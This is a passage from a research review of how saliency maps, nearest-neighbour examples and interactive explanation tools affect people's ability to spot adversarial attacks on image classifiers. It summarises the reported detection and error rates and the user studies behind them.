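The ranges cover the three networks. Fifty pixels are less than 1% of these 88 by 88 images, so the maps narrow the search considerably, but the score does not count highlighted pixels unrelated to the attack. Ye and colleagues state that the method does not work for attacks on the whole image, such as PGD. They considered such attacks impractical here because the attacker would have to break into the radar system.

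All three studies scored the maps only on attacked images, so their scores measure how well a map locates an attack once someone knows the image was attacked. A program that highlights the top 50 pixels will also highlight 50 on a clean image. In the radar images, the scatterers sit on the vehicle, where a map of a clean image might also be bright.

This matters because, when attacks are rare, most of the maps a reviewer opens will belong to clean images. The radar detector caught between 66% and 86% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate, so if 1% of images were attacked, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The reviewer would need to see some difference between maps of attacked images and maps of clean ones, and none of these studies looked for one. An attacker can also manipulate the explanation, as *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) demonstrates for CLIP,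 so a normal-looking map does not prove that an image is clean.

### Explanations as automatic detectors

A program might detect an attack without anyone looking at a saliency map, if attacks leave a trace in how a network reaches its answer. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* with VGG-Face, a network that recognises people. They reasoned that the network identifies the person in a clean photograph largely from features people can name, such as eyes and noses, while an attack works through other parts of the network.

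The researchers looked for the neurons, the network's basic units, that correspond to each facial feature. For the nose, they replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed most. They also pasted the original nose into other faces and noted which neurons changed least. They called the neurons on both lists "witnesses" for the nose. They then built a second version of the network that amplifies the witnesses and dampens the other neurons. If the two versions classify the photograph as different people, the detector flags it.

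Tao and colleagues reported that the detector caught 94% of adversarial examples on average across seven attacks. It raised false alarms on 9.91% of clean images from one collection and on 8.97% of 1,000 clean images from another. An existing detector caught 55% and had a false-alarm rate of 23.3% on the first collection.

Later tests found much lower detection rates. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini reported that even attacks designed without regard to the detector could reduce its detection rate to zero, according to *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023). In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, a later version of that paper, Ma and Ye (2025) tried to reproduce the original figures with the published code. In six tests with the default settings, the detector caught 19% to 66% of the adversarial examples, whereas Tao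 and colleagues had reported 85% to 98%.

The difference came from a setting called β, which controls how strongly the second network amplifies a witness neuron with value v:

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))v

Here min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation of the witnesses' values in that layer. For a neuron five standard deviations above the minimum, the default β of 60 multiplies the value by about 1.23, and a β of 5 by about 1.78. Ma and Ye matched the published detection rates exactly, but only by choosing β separately for each test, from 8 to 19. An operator could not do this without knowing which attack to expect. The results also changed with the operating system and the software that ran the network.

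Ma and Ye criticised the original evaluation for using a test set with no clean images. The criticism is correct for the detection rates, but Tao and colleagues measured false alarms separately. Still, a detector tuned differently for each attack has a different false-alarm rate at each setting, and the original paper gives only one rate per collection.

Ma and Ye also ran the detector on 6,705 images they had generated with the Carlini–Wagner attack. With β at 5, it flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the classifier, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that the classifier still labelled correctly. Ma and Ye count those 4,948 as false positives, but these images had also been attacked, so the figure does not show how often the detector would flag an untouched photograph. The detector flagged 93% of all the images, so this test does not show that it can distinguish successful attacks from failed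 ones.

### Neighbours at every layer

A nearest-neighbour display shows training images instead of a heat map. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) extended the idea to every layer of the network. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, its representation, and the program finds the k training images with the most similar representations at that layer. An adversarial example looks almost like the original, so its neighbours in the early layers tend to come from the true class. By the last layer, its neighbours come from the wrong class, matching the network's prediction.

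Suppose a network with three layers labels an attacked stop sign "speed limit", and the program finds five neighbours at each layer.

| Layer | Nearest training images | Neighbours that disagree with "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, closest to the input | 5 stop signs | 5 |
| 2 | 3 stop signs, 2 speed-limit signs | 3 |
| 3, closest to the output | 5 speed-limit signs | 0 |

The total number of disagreeing neighbours is the nonconformity of the label, here 5 + 3 + 0 = 8. To find out whether 8 is unusual, the program needs a calibration set of clean, correctly labelled images that the network did not learn from. It counts the neighbours that disagree with the true label of each calibration image, and then calculates the share of these images whose count is at least as high as that of the new one:

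p = (calibration images with a count of 8 or more) / (all calibration images)

If 2 of 100 calibration images reach 8, the p-value of "speed limit" is 0.02, which means that very few clean images have so little support for their true label.

The program repeats the calculation for every possible label. For "stop sign", there are 0 + 2 + 5 = 7 disagreeing neighbours. If 3 of the 100 calibration images have at least 7, the label's p-value is 0.03. The method chooses the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the answer's credibility. Here it would correct the label to "stop sign", but with a credibility of only 0.03. The method also reports a "confidence", which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value. The confidence here is 0.98, which would mislead a reviewer who didn't also see the credibility.

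At layer 3, the reviewer in this example would see a stop sign next to five speed-limit signs. That mismatch is obvious, but the reviewer could already see it from the label "speed limit". The reviewer learns something new from how the neighbours change between layers, which a display of only the last layer would hide. Papernot and Frosst demonstrate this change in *How to know when machine learning does not know* with a slider that makes an image gradually more adversarial. Neighbours from the wrong class appear first at the output layer and last at the layer nearest the input.

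Neighbours from several classes do not prove that an image has been attacked. Papernot and McDaniel found that clean images also had neighbours from more classes in the early layers than in the later ones, although attacked images had more still. A person who sees a few stray neighbours in layer 1 cannot tell whether this is normal for the network. Comparing the image with calibration images shows whether it is, so the credibility score, which uses that comparison, may be more informative than the pictures.

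Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with 75 neighbours per layer on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. It was about as accurate as the network alone on clean images, and the table shows its accuracy on attacked images. The basic iterative method is PGD without a random starting point.

| Images | Attack | Network alone | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Basic iterative method | 0.7% | 16.8% |
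| Handwritten digits | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers | Basic iterative method | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| House numbers | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Basic iterative method | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The neighbours usually recovered the right label after the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most students in *Hide and Seek* failed to spot this attack, so the neighbours could provide information that people miss by eye. They seldom recovered the label after the basic iterative method, but most of the remaining wrong answers had low credibility. For attacked traffic signs, the network's probabilities mostly exceeded 0.9, while credibility clustered around 0.2.

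However, a credibility of 0.2 is not rare among clean images. Clean images resemble the calibration set, so the p-value of the true label should be 0.2 or lower for about a fifth of them. Credibility is the largest p-value of any label, so it is at least as high as the true label's p-value. Flagging every image with a credibility of 0.2 or less could therefore raise false alarms on up to about a fifth of clean images, and would still miss attacked images with slightly higher scores.

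An attacker who knows about the method can target the neighbours too. Papernot and McDaniel altered images so that their first-layer representation resembled that of a training image from another class. This attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70% of house numbers. However, it allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.03). Many of the altered images were ambiguous or looked like the wrong digit. A reviewer might notice the tampering, but might also agree with the wrong label.

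Neighbours can also suggest why a classifier misread an unaltered photograph. A well-known network labelled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel displayed the ten nearest training images of basketball players, and many showed a ball of similar colour in the air near the top of the picture. When they cropped the football out, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours became tennis players, many dressed in white, on green lawns. These neighbours visibly share something with the photograph, which need not be true after an attack. But the researchers selected neighbours only from the class that the network predicted, so the neighbours' labels would match the prediction even if the image were adversarial.

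## Do saliency maps and example images help people see that a classifier has been fooled?

An attack can leave traces in a saliency map or among an image's neighbours, but these traces help only reviewers who can interpret them. Three controlled experiments compared people with and without these displays, and the results conflict. People who saw only the image regions behind a label accepted more of an attacked classifier's wrong answers. Saliency maps helped people predict a classifier's mistakes on difficult photographs. Neighbouring images may have helped people judge labels for everyday objects, but they led people to accept more wrong labels for dog breeds.

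### Attacked images in fragments

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked ImageNet photographs from 20 classes by taking small repeated steps along the gradient, much as PGD does. The attack cut ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Stock and Cisse then showed each picture with the classifier's label to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered yes or no to whether the label was relevant. Because the question was about the label, the experiment measured whether people recognised errors when prompted, not whether they suspected an attack.

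In one version, workers saw the whole altered photograph. In the other, they saw only the eight regions that LIME had ranked highest for the label, so they could not compare those regions with the rest of the scene. The researchers ran the two versions three days apart to limit the effect of memory.

Workers accepted 22.01% of the wrong labels when they saw whole images and 30.80% when they saw only the regions LIME highlighted. Stock and Cisse counted this rise as a benefit because an error that looks reasonable to the user has less impact. That makes sense if a label only has to be plausible, but a reviewer looking for attacks needs to reject wrong labels, and the share that workers rejected fell from 78% to 69%.

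Some of the extra agreement was justified. Stock and Cisse looked at pictures whose labels workers mostly rejected when shown the whole image but accepted when shown the regions. In one, LIME had isolated a tripod that really was in the scene, which showed that the label had some basis. In others, such as pictures labelled "torch" and "honeycomb", the label did not seem correct for the whole image, but the isolated regions made it plausible by hiding the evidence against it.

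The paper gives no error bars for the two agreement rates. Twenty classes of ImageNet's validation set contain about 1,000 images, and if workers judged most of them, a gap of nearly nine points is unlikely to be due to chance. More seriously, the attack experiment reports no judgements of correctly labelled images. Without them we can't calculate a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether LIME's regions made people worse at telling right labels from wrong ones or just more inclined to agree with any label.

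Stock and Cisse attacked only images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They took the 22% agreement as a sign that people could often easily find the new label in the picture too. In a separate test on unaltered ImageNet photographs, at least four of five workers accepted the classifier's label for about 58% of the images that ResNet-101 had got wrong according to the official labels. Many of these pictures contained several objects, and the classifier had named one that the official label didn't cover.

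### Predicting errors on natural adversarial images

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which label a classifier had chosen, rather than whether the label was right. They argued that people need to anticipate a classifier's errors before they can oversee it effectively. No attacker had altered any of the images.

The experiment used 89 photographs from 30 categories, with ResNet-50 as the classifier:

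- 30 ordinary photographs that it classified correctly
- 29 ordinary photographs that it got wrong
- 30 natural adversarial images, which it also got wrong

For each photograph, participants chose between two labels. If the classifier was wrong, the options were its answer and the true label, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for one natural adversarial image of an accordion. If the classifier was right, the options were the true label and the class most easily confused with it.

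The researchers randomly assigned 160 participants, 40 to each group, to see no explanation, saliency maps, example images, or both. The paper does not describe their backgrounds. For each question, a program picked four training images, two from each of the two classes. It simulated a learner that classified the photograph after studying the four images, and kept the first set that led the learner to the classifier's answer with a probability above 0.8. So when the classifier was wrong, the examples were meant to lead towards the wrong label.

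Folke and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. For natural adversarial images, their formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.06 + 1.01·S + 0.46·E − 0.53·S·E

Here p is the probability that a participant correctly predicts the classifier's label. S is 1 if the participant saw saliency maps and 0 otherwise, and E is defined the same way for example images. The last term applies only when the participant saw both. Its negative sign means that the two kinds of explanation together helped less than the sum of their separate effects.

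A total t corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Without explanations, t is −1.06, so the probability is 26%. With saliency maps, t is −1.06 + 1.01 = −0.05, so the probability is 49%. The probabilities for the ordinary photographs come from the paper's remaining coefficients.

| Explanation | Natural adversarial images | Ordinary errors | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
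| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

These values are for a typical participant and category, and they differ slightly from simple averages. The saliency and example coefficients each have a standard error of 0.12. With the 26% baseline held fixed, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 55% with saliency maps and from 30% to 41% with examples. Folke and colleagues describe the benefit of the maps as about four times that of the examples, but judging by their coefficients, it was only a little more than twice as large.

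Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People without explanations did much worse when predicting the classifier's errors, because they usually expected it to label the image as they would. Saliency maps weakened that assumption but only raised accuracy to about 50%, so a reviewer relying on these predictions would still fail to anticipate about half of the errors.

The last column of the table lets us separate people's ability to detect errors from a general tendency to expect them. Choosing the wrong label amounts to predicting an error, so it counts as a hit when the classifier was wrong and as a false alarm when it was right. For natural adversarial images, sensitivity (d′) was roughly 1.3 without explanations, 1.6 with saliency maps, 0.8 with examples and 1.1 with both. These estimates are rough because the wrong options on correctly classified images were not the classifier's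 own answers. They suggest that the maps made people slightly better at telling errors from correct classifications, while the examples mainly made them expect more errors.

The harm done by that suspicion depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the experiment, it misclassified two-thirds of the photographs. Suppose instead that it gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, and that all 50 are natural adversarial images. At the rates in the table, people without explanations would anticipate 13 of the errors and wrongly expect errors on about 26 other images. Those numbers would rise to 24 and 50 with saliency maps, and to 18 and about 110 with examples.

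In an experiment by Folke and colleagues, saliency maps helped people more with natural adversarial images than with ordinary errors. The researchers suggested that the maps reveal when a classifier responds to strange features, which it tends to do on natural adversarial images. The experiment does not show whether the maps would also help people with deliberate attacks. The researchers expected these to be easier for people than natural adversarial images, since they often distort a picture visibly. But many attacks make changes that people miss, and a map of an attacked image may highlight the main object just as a normal map would.

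### Heat maps against nearest neighbours

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. It tested heat maps and nearest-neighbour examples on both attacked and unaltered images. The main experiment included 320 lay participants from Prolific, after excluding people who failed easy control questions. Half worked with ImageNet pictures of everyday objects and animals, and half with Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

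Each participant saw a picture with the label and confidence score from ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same family, and decided whether the label was correct. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five displays:

- the confidence score alone
- the score and a Grad-CAM map
- the score and an extremal perturbation map, which marks the pixels that best preserve the label's score
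- the score and a map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier
- the score and the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class

After five practice questions with feedback, each participant answered 30 scored questions. The pictures included equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, photographs misclassified without an attack, and images attacked with PGD at ε = 16/255. Participants did not know which images had been attacked. Before each question, they all read a definition of the label and saw three random training images from that class. The experiment therefore tested whether similar examples help people who have already seen random ones.

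| Images and display | Correct labels accepted | Ordinary errors rejected | Attacked images rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | about 71% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet: Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | about 70% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet: extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | about 75% | 73.9% |
| ImageNet: prominent object | 83.8% | 60.4% | about 72% | 72.1% |
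| ImageNet: three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Dogs: confidence only | 75.1% | 41.7% | about 68% | 61.7% |
| Dogs: Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 39.5% | about 65% | 60.6% |
| Dogs: extremal perturbation | 79.0% | 32.5% | about 59% | 56.7% |
| Dogs: prominent object | 71.2% | 46.2% | about 67% | 61.7% |
| Dogs: three neighbours | 79.6% | 33.0% | about 58% | 57.2% |

The paper reports the exact rate for attacked images only for neighbours on ImageNet. The other rates are estimates based on overall accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images, assuming that a third of each group's questions showed an attacked image. For neighbours on ImageNet, this calculation matches the reported rate to within 0.01 points.

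#### Everyday objects

Participants who saw neighbours had the highest overall accuracy on ImageNet. They accepted more correct labels and rejected more wrong ones than participants who saw only a confidence score, so they were not simply more suspicious. For attacked images, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.9 with neighbours and 1.6 with the score alone.

The advantage of neighbours was small. Nguyen and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between neighbours and two of the heat maps, Grad-CAM and the prominent-object map. They reported no such difference between neighbours and the confidence score alone, where the gap was 3.6 points with a standard error of about 1.8. On attacked images the gap was about four points, but each group gave only about 300 answers, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants with extremal perturbation maps rejected about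 as many attacked images as those with neighbours.

When neighbours did help, they gave the reviewer something to contrast with the image. In one example, an attack changed the label of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, to "lorikeet". The heat maps highlighted the bird, as they might for either label. The neighbours showed real lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern the bird in the picture lacked, and a reviewer can notice that difference without understanding the classifier.

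Participants also caught fewer errors when the classifier was more confident. For ordinary errors with a confidence below 30%, they rejected 79% of the labels without an explanation and 89% with neighbours. For those with a confidence of at least 80%, they rejected only 43% and 45%. Neighbours therefore helped most when the low confidence score was already some warning. Nguyen and colleagues divided the attacked images equally among the same three levels of difficulty, but an attacker can aim for high confidence every time.

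#### Dog breeds

On dog images, participants who saw neighbours or extremal perturbation maps were significantly less accurate overall than those who saw only a confidence score. Their rejection rate for attacked images was about ten percentage points lower. The maps often highlighted a dog's face or body without showing what distinguished one breed from another. The neighbours often came from an almost identical breed, so the attacked picture appeared to match them. In one case, an attack changed a collie's label to "Shetland sheepdog", and the neighbours looked very much like the collie.

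Most of this harm came from participants being more willing to accept labels. Those shown neighbours also accepted more of the correct labels than those shown the score alone, 79.6% compared with 75.1%. For attacked dog images, d′, which measures how well participants distinguished correct labels from wrong ones, was between about 1.0 and 1.2 with every display. Lay participants could not tell the breeds apart well enough to use the displays as evidence, but the displays still made them more inclined to agree with the classifier.

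When most labels are right, an inclination to accept them can look like an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how common each kind of image is in the full collection. A rule that accepts a dog label whenever its confidence reaches 50% made the right decision for 81.14% of images. People shown a confidence score or a heat map did worse, while those shown neighbours reached 82.88%. About 71% of the dog photographs were correctly classified with high confidence, and participants shown neighbours accepted nearly all of those labels. An operator who tested neighbours only on ordinary images might adopt them without discovering that they lead people to accept more attacked images.

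#### Machine-learning researchers

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five used Grad-CAM and six used neighbours, and all were familiar with the method they used.

| Display | Experts | Unaltered images judged correctly | Attacked images rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
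| Grad-CAM | 5 | 67.3% (70 of 104) | 69.6% (32 of 46) | 68.0% |
| Three neighbours | 6 | 78.4% (91 of 116) | 73.4% (47 of 64) | 76.7% |

The experts with neighbours did better overall, but the four-point difference on attacked images is only a few answers. No expert saw only the confidence score, so this test cannot show that either display helped. The experts also did no better on attacked images than lay participants with the same displays. Knowing how Grad-CAM works does not help someone recognise a lorikeet, and the test did not include people with expert knowledge of the pictured subjects, such as dog breeders, who might have used the neighbours quite differently.

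### Why the experiments disagree

These results conflict partly because the tasks are scored differently. An explanation that makes a wrong label seem more plausible raises the score in one task and lowers it in another.

| Experiment | Did participants see the classifier's label? | Question | Choosing or accepting the wrong label counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Cisse | Yes | Is this label relevant? | Agreement, which softens the error |
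| Folke and colleagues | No | Which label did the classifier choose? | A correct prediction |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Is this label correct? | A mistake |

Suppose a saliency map of the accordion highlights its ridged surface, and the viewer realises why a program might call it a breastplate. In the prediction task, this helps the viewer correctly pick "breastplate". In the other two tasks, the same insight might persuade the viewer to accept the wrong label. To use the insight well, the viewer must understand why the classifier gave its answer without becoming more inclined to believe it. None of the experiments tested the same people on both predicting the classifier's answer and deciding whether to accept it.

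In the prediction task, the maps slightly reduced accuracy on correctly classified images, from 97% to 95%. If they had only made the classifier's answers more plausible, accuracy should not have fallen, because those answers were also the true labels. The drop suggests that the maps also reminded people that the classifier might be wrong. A reviewer who already suspects an attack has less need of that reminder.

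The example images also differed. Folke and colleagues showed examples from both possible classes, while Nguyen and colleagues showed neighbours only from the class the classifier had predicted. Viewers of the dog pictures saw several Shetland sheepdogs but no collies, so they had to remember what a collie looks like. Showing neighbours from both breeds might make the mismatch easier to see, but someone would first have to guess the true class. Neighbours at earlier layers could help with that guess, since they tend to come from the true class after an attack.

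The task also depends on how similar the wrong label is to the right one. In both experiments with altered images, the attacks could produce any wrong label, and such attacks often produce a similar class, such as another bird or another breed. An attack that aims for a particular wrong label may produce a less plausible one. Almost anyone can reject the label "iPod" for a picture of a baseball player without help. Visual explanations could therefore help most when the two classes are similar, but that is also when example images from the wrong class look most convincing.

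### Saliency maps in other tasks

A much larger set of studies shows the same pattern. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, from searches in February 2024. Of the 47 studies that compared showing a map with showing no explanation, 26 found at least one benefit, 33 found at least one case of no effect and 14 found at least one cost. These counts overlap because a study could find a benefit for some images and a cost for others. They also give small and large effects equal weight, so 26 out of 47 does not mean that a map helps about half of the time.

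Müller separated tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer, from tasks about the picture, such as naming the object. Saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, but usually only when its answer was wrong. In tasks about the picture, they usually helped only when the AI was right. The two later experiments fit this division well. Folke and colleagues asked people about the classifier, and maps helped them predict its errors. When Nguyen and colleagues asked about the picture, Grad-CAM led people to accept correct ImageNet labels more often, by 3.5 points, but not to reject wrong ones more often.

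A reviewer checking for attacks has to decide both what the picture shows and whether the classifier reached its answer in a normal way. The review is more encouraging about the second task. Its most consistent evidence of benefits came from studies where people looked for bugs or biases, such as a classifier that relies on a caption instead of the object. Such a fault affects many pictures in a similar way, so a user can learn to recognise it. Maps did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar classes, apparently because these maps, like the dog maps, looked almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

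The studies in Müller's review were often limited. At least 62% used lay participants, and only about 53% reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed. Müller included studies regardless of quality to cover a wide range of tasks. The review lists the images in Folke and colleagues' experiment as adversarial attacks, but they were unaltered photographs, so the review should not be taken as evidence that maps help people recognise attacks.

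An earlier experiment found that people struggle to apply what a saliency map shows to a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds and varying knowledge of machine learning. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse. They saw 12 similar training images with the classifier's results, some of them wrong. Half also saw saliency maps of those 12 images, but not of the photograph they had to judge. None of the photographs had been altered by an attacker.

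Participants with saliency maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the classifier's results, compared with 55.1% without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one answer out of 14. Showing the classifier's scores made no significant difference. Even with maps, participants correctly predicted only 43.8% of the cases where the classifier missed an animal and 49.2% of those where it detected one that was not there.

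Across all groups, participants expected the classifier to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right for 42.9% of the photographs. Similarly, participants who saw no explanations in Folke and colleagues' experiment assumed that the classifier would agree with them.

The maps did change what people paid attention to. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they thought the classifier used were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those without maps. Participants with maps were also less likely to mention lighting, background or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues warned that maps might distract people from these general properties, which can also affect the classifier's answer. Maps might also distract people from attacks that recolour a whole photograph or add faint noise everywhere.

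### Would a meaningless heat map help as much?

An extra display might change people's answers even if it contained no information about the classifier, because it could make them spend longer on a picture or make the program seem more competent. To test whether a saliency map's content matters, researchers need to compare the map with a similar-looking display that does not explain the classifier's answer.

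The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues included a prominent-object map, which marked whatever stood out in the picture, whichever label the classifier had chosen. On ImageNet, participants' accuracy with this map did not differ significantly from their accuracy with Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation. On dog images, participants with the prominent-object map rejected more ordinary errors than any other group, but they also accepted the fewest correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the map's poor explanations had made people less willing to agree with the classifier. A map can therefore raise the hit rate, the share of errors that people reject, just by looking unconvincing.

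Automatic scores also did not reliably predict whether a real map would help people. Nguyen and colleagues used three scores to measure how well Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps overlapped with boxes people had drawn around the objects, then compared these scores with participants' accuracy on 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in every other case. The scores measure how well a map locates the object rather than an attacker's changes, but the results still show why a program that accurately locates altered regions needs a separate test with people.

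Evidence from text also supports this. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify deceptive reviews with help from a program that highlighted words. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that the highlights increased people's trust in the program's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. Although greater trust improves decisions when a program is usually right, it makes them worse when an attacker has chosen the program's answer. The size of the effect may differ for images, because highlighted words are easier to interpret than coloured patches on a photograph.

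Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a mathematical reason to expect modest gains. A program calculates an explanation from the image and the classifier's answer. A perfect decision-maker who already had both would learn nothing new from it:

R(image, answer, explanation) = R(image, answer)

R is the best average score anyone could achieve on a task using the information in brackets. Real people do not use all the information in a picture, so an explanation can still help by directing their attention to something they would have missed. How much this helps depends on how much they were missing and whether they can understand what the display shows. Lay participants could have improved a lot on the dog images, but they lacked the knowledge to interpret the neighbours.

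The equation assumes that the decision-maker knows how images, answers and outcomes are related, which no reviewer fully does. It also applies only to explanations based on the image and the answer, whereas neighbours come from the training collection. A reviewer who has never seen a lorikeet learns something from photographs of lorikeets that the equation's perfect decision-maker would already know.

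Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. It covers many tasks besides images, so it is weak evidence about any particular display. They also calculated how much information about a disease different explanations contained on their own, for a medical task based on patient data that included chest X-rays. Example images contained more than LIME or SHAP, another method that scores parts of the input, but all contained far less than the patient data. The calculation involved no doctors, and Guo and colleagues caution that the explanation with the most information may not help people most.

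## What do interactive tools add, and what have experts done with them?

The displays in those experiments were fixed. An interactive display would let users hide part of a saliency map, view more neighbours, or change the picture and run the classifier again. A reviewer who suspects an attack could, for example, cover an odd-looking patch to see whether the label changes.

The most useful experiment would give practitioners an interactive display and a mix of attacked and clean images, some flagged by an attack detector. It would count the attacks they caught, the false alarms they cleared, and the attacks they noticed without a warning. No such study appears to have been published.

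In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) describe a prototype in which users sort image cards into "poisoned" and "benign" with the help of Grad-CAM maps. Its design comes closest to testing this report's question, but the paper lists open questions and reports no results, so nobody knows how well people would do at the task. They also warn that attackers can target the explanation maps, so designers need to find out which maps withstand attack before an analyst relies on them.

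*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) followed lay people who used an AI system through a web interface while it came under several types of real attack, though they apparently had no images to judge. They had strategies for finding the attacks, so their recognition was prompted. One participant noticed that a profile had changed and confirmed it on the notifications page. Two others said they found the hardest-to-see type because they understood the AI model, which a chart in the interface helped them do. But one participant, who always checked the same two screens in the same order, missed that type every time, and another suspected an attack but dismissed the suspicion. The explanations helped only people who looked at the right screen and knew what it should normally show.

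The rest of the evidence comes from experiments on ordinary errors and from tools for studying attacks that the user already knows about.

### Steering a bird classifier

The best comparison of fixed and interactive explanations used bird photographs, none of them attacked. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) started from a classifier called CHM-Corr. It finds the 50 training photographs most similar to a new photograph, divides the new photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, and compares each patch with the corresponding patches in those 50. The patch similarities determine the label. The fixed explanation shows five training photographs from the predicted class and marks the patches that match best.

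The interactive version, CHM-Corr++, also lets the user choose which patches the classifier should compare, then produces a new label and explanation. In one example, the classifier used only patches from a bird's body and labelled it a summer tanager. When the user added the patches containing the beak, the label changed to "cardinal", the correct label.

Eighteen people, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original label. Nguyen and colleagues chose the pictures so that half of the original labels were wrong.

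| | Fixed explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Approximate d′ | 1.30 | 1.35 |

The controls made almost no difference, and both groups accepted about 40% of the wrong labels. The participants did not ignore the controls, using them about twice per picture on average. The study had 18 participants who differed widely from one another, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the results give no sign of a large one.

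What mattered more was how the classifier responded to the steering.

| After the user chose new patches | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label stayed the same | 90.8% | 52.6% |
| Label changed to a wrong one | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Label changed from wrong to right | – | 65.4% |

People trusted a label more when it stayed the same after their changes. This was reasonable, because the published averages imply that the label changed for roughly a quarter of the pictures the classifier had got right and more than half of those it had got wrong. But a changed label was still an unreliable sign of an error. Participants rejected wrong labels that stayed the same only slightly more than half of the time, and they wrongly rejected a quarter of the correct labels that changed. These two effects may explain why overall accuracy barely changed.

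Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the birds were too easy to find. Most were in the centre of the picture, so the classifier was usually using the right patches already. Steering might help more in a cluttered scene.

Steering might also help with some attacks. If an attacker had pasted a patch onto one corner, a user could leave that corner out and see whether the label changed, much as LIME greys out parts of a picture. But if the attacker had slightly altered every pixel, every region the user could choose would contain part of the attack, and an unchanged label might wrongly reassure the user. The experiment didn't test either case.

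### Which controls people prefer

Asking people whether they like a control is much easier than measuring what they catch with it. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, asked 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning to try three kinds of explanation for a bird classifier:

- heat maps
- lists of concepts, such as "wings", with a bar showing the importance of each
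- prototypes, which are image regions that a model has learned from its training pictures and uses for comparison

Each kind of explanation came in a fixed version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a filter that hid the less important parts of the explanation. The second had an overlay that named the part of the bird under the cursor or marked where a named part was. The third let users edit the bird, for example by changing a red wing to blue, and see how the explanation and the label changed.

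The researchers used mock-ups to control exactly what each explanation showed. Participants had about two minutes with each of the 12 versions, then used the explanation to say which parts of the bird mattered most and least. They never had to decide whether a label was right, so the study has no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

Participants significantly preferred overlays to fixed explanations and found that overlays made it easier to connect highlighted pixels with parts of the bird. Many also liked the filter, and 12 said it made the explanations less overwhelming. But their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions, so a reviewer could prefer a display without understanding the classifier any better.

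The editing controls are the most relevant to attacks, because they let the user test an idea about the classifier. They were also the hardest to use. Participants could edit six features with two options each, which made 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, they changed one feature at a time and undid the change before trying another. This is a sensible way to isolate a cause, but 11 participants still struggled because the effects of the features depended on each other. Twelve found the edits overwhelming. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend making the controls independent of each other and limiting how many outcomes a user can produce.

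An attack would make this problem worse. The attacker's changes do not correspond to a wing or a beak, so a menu of bird parts gives the user no way to undo them.

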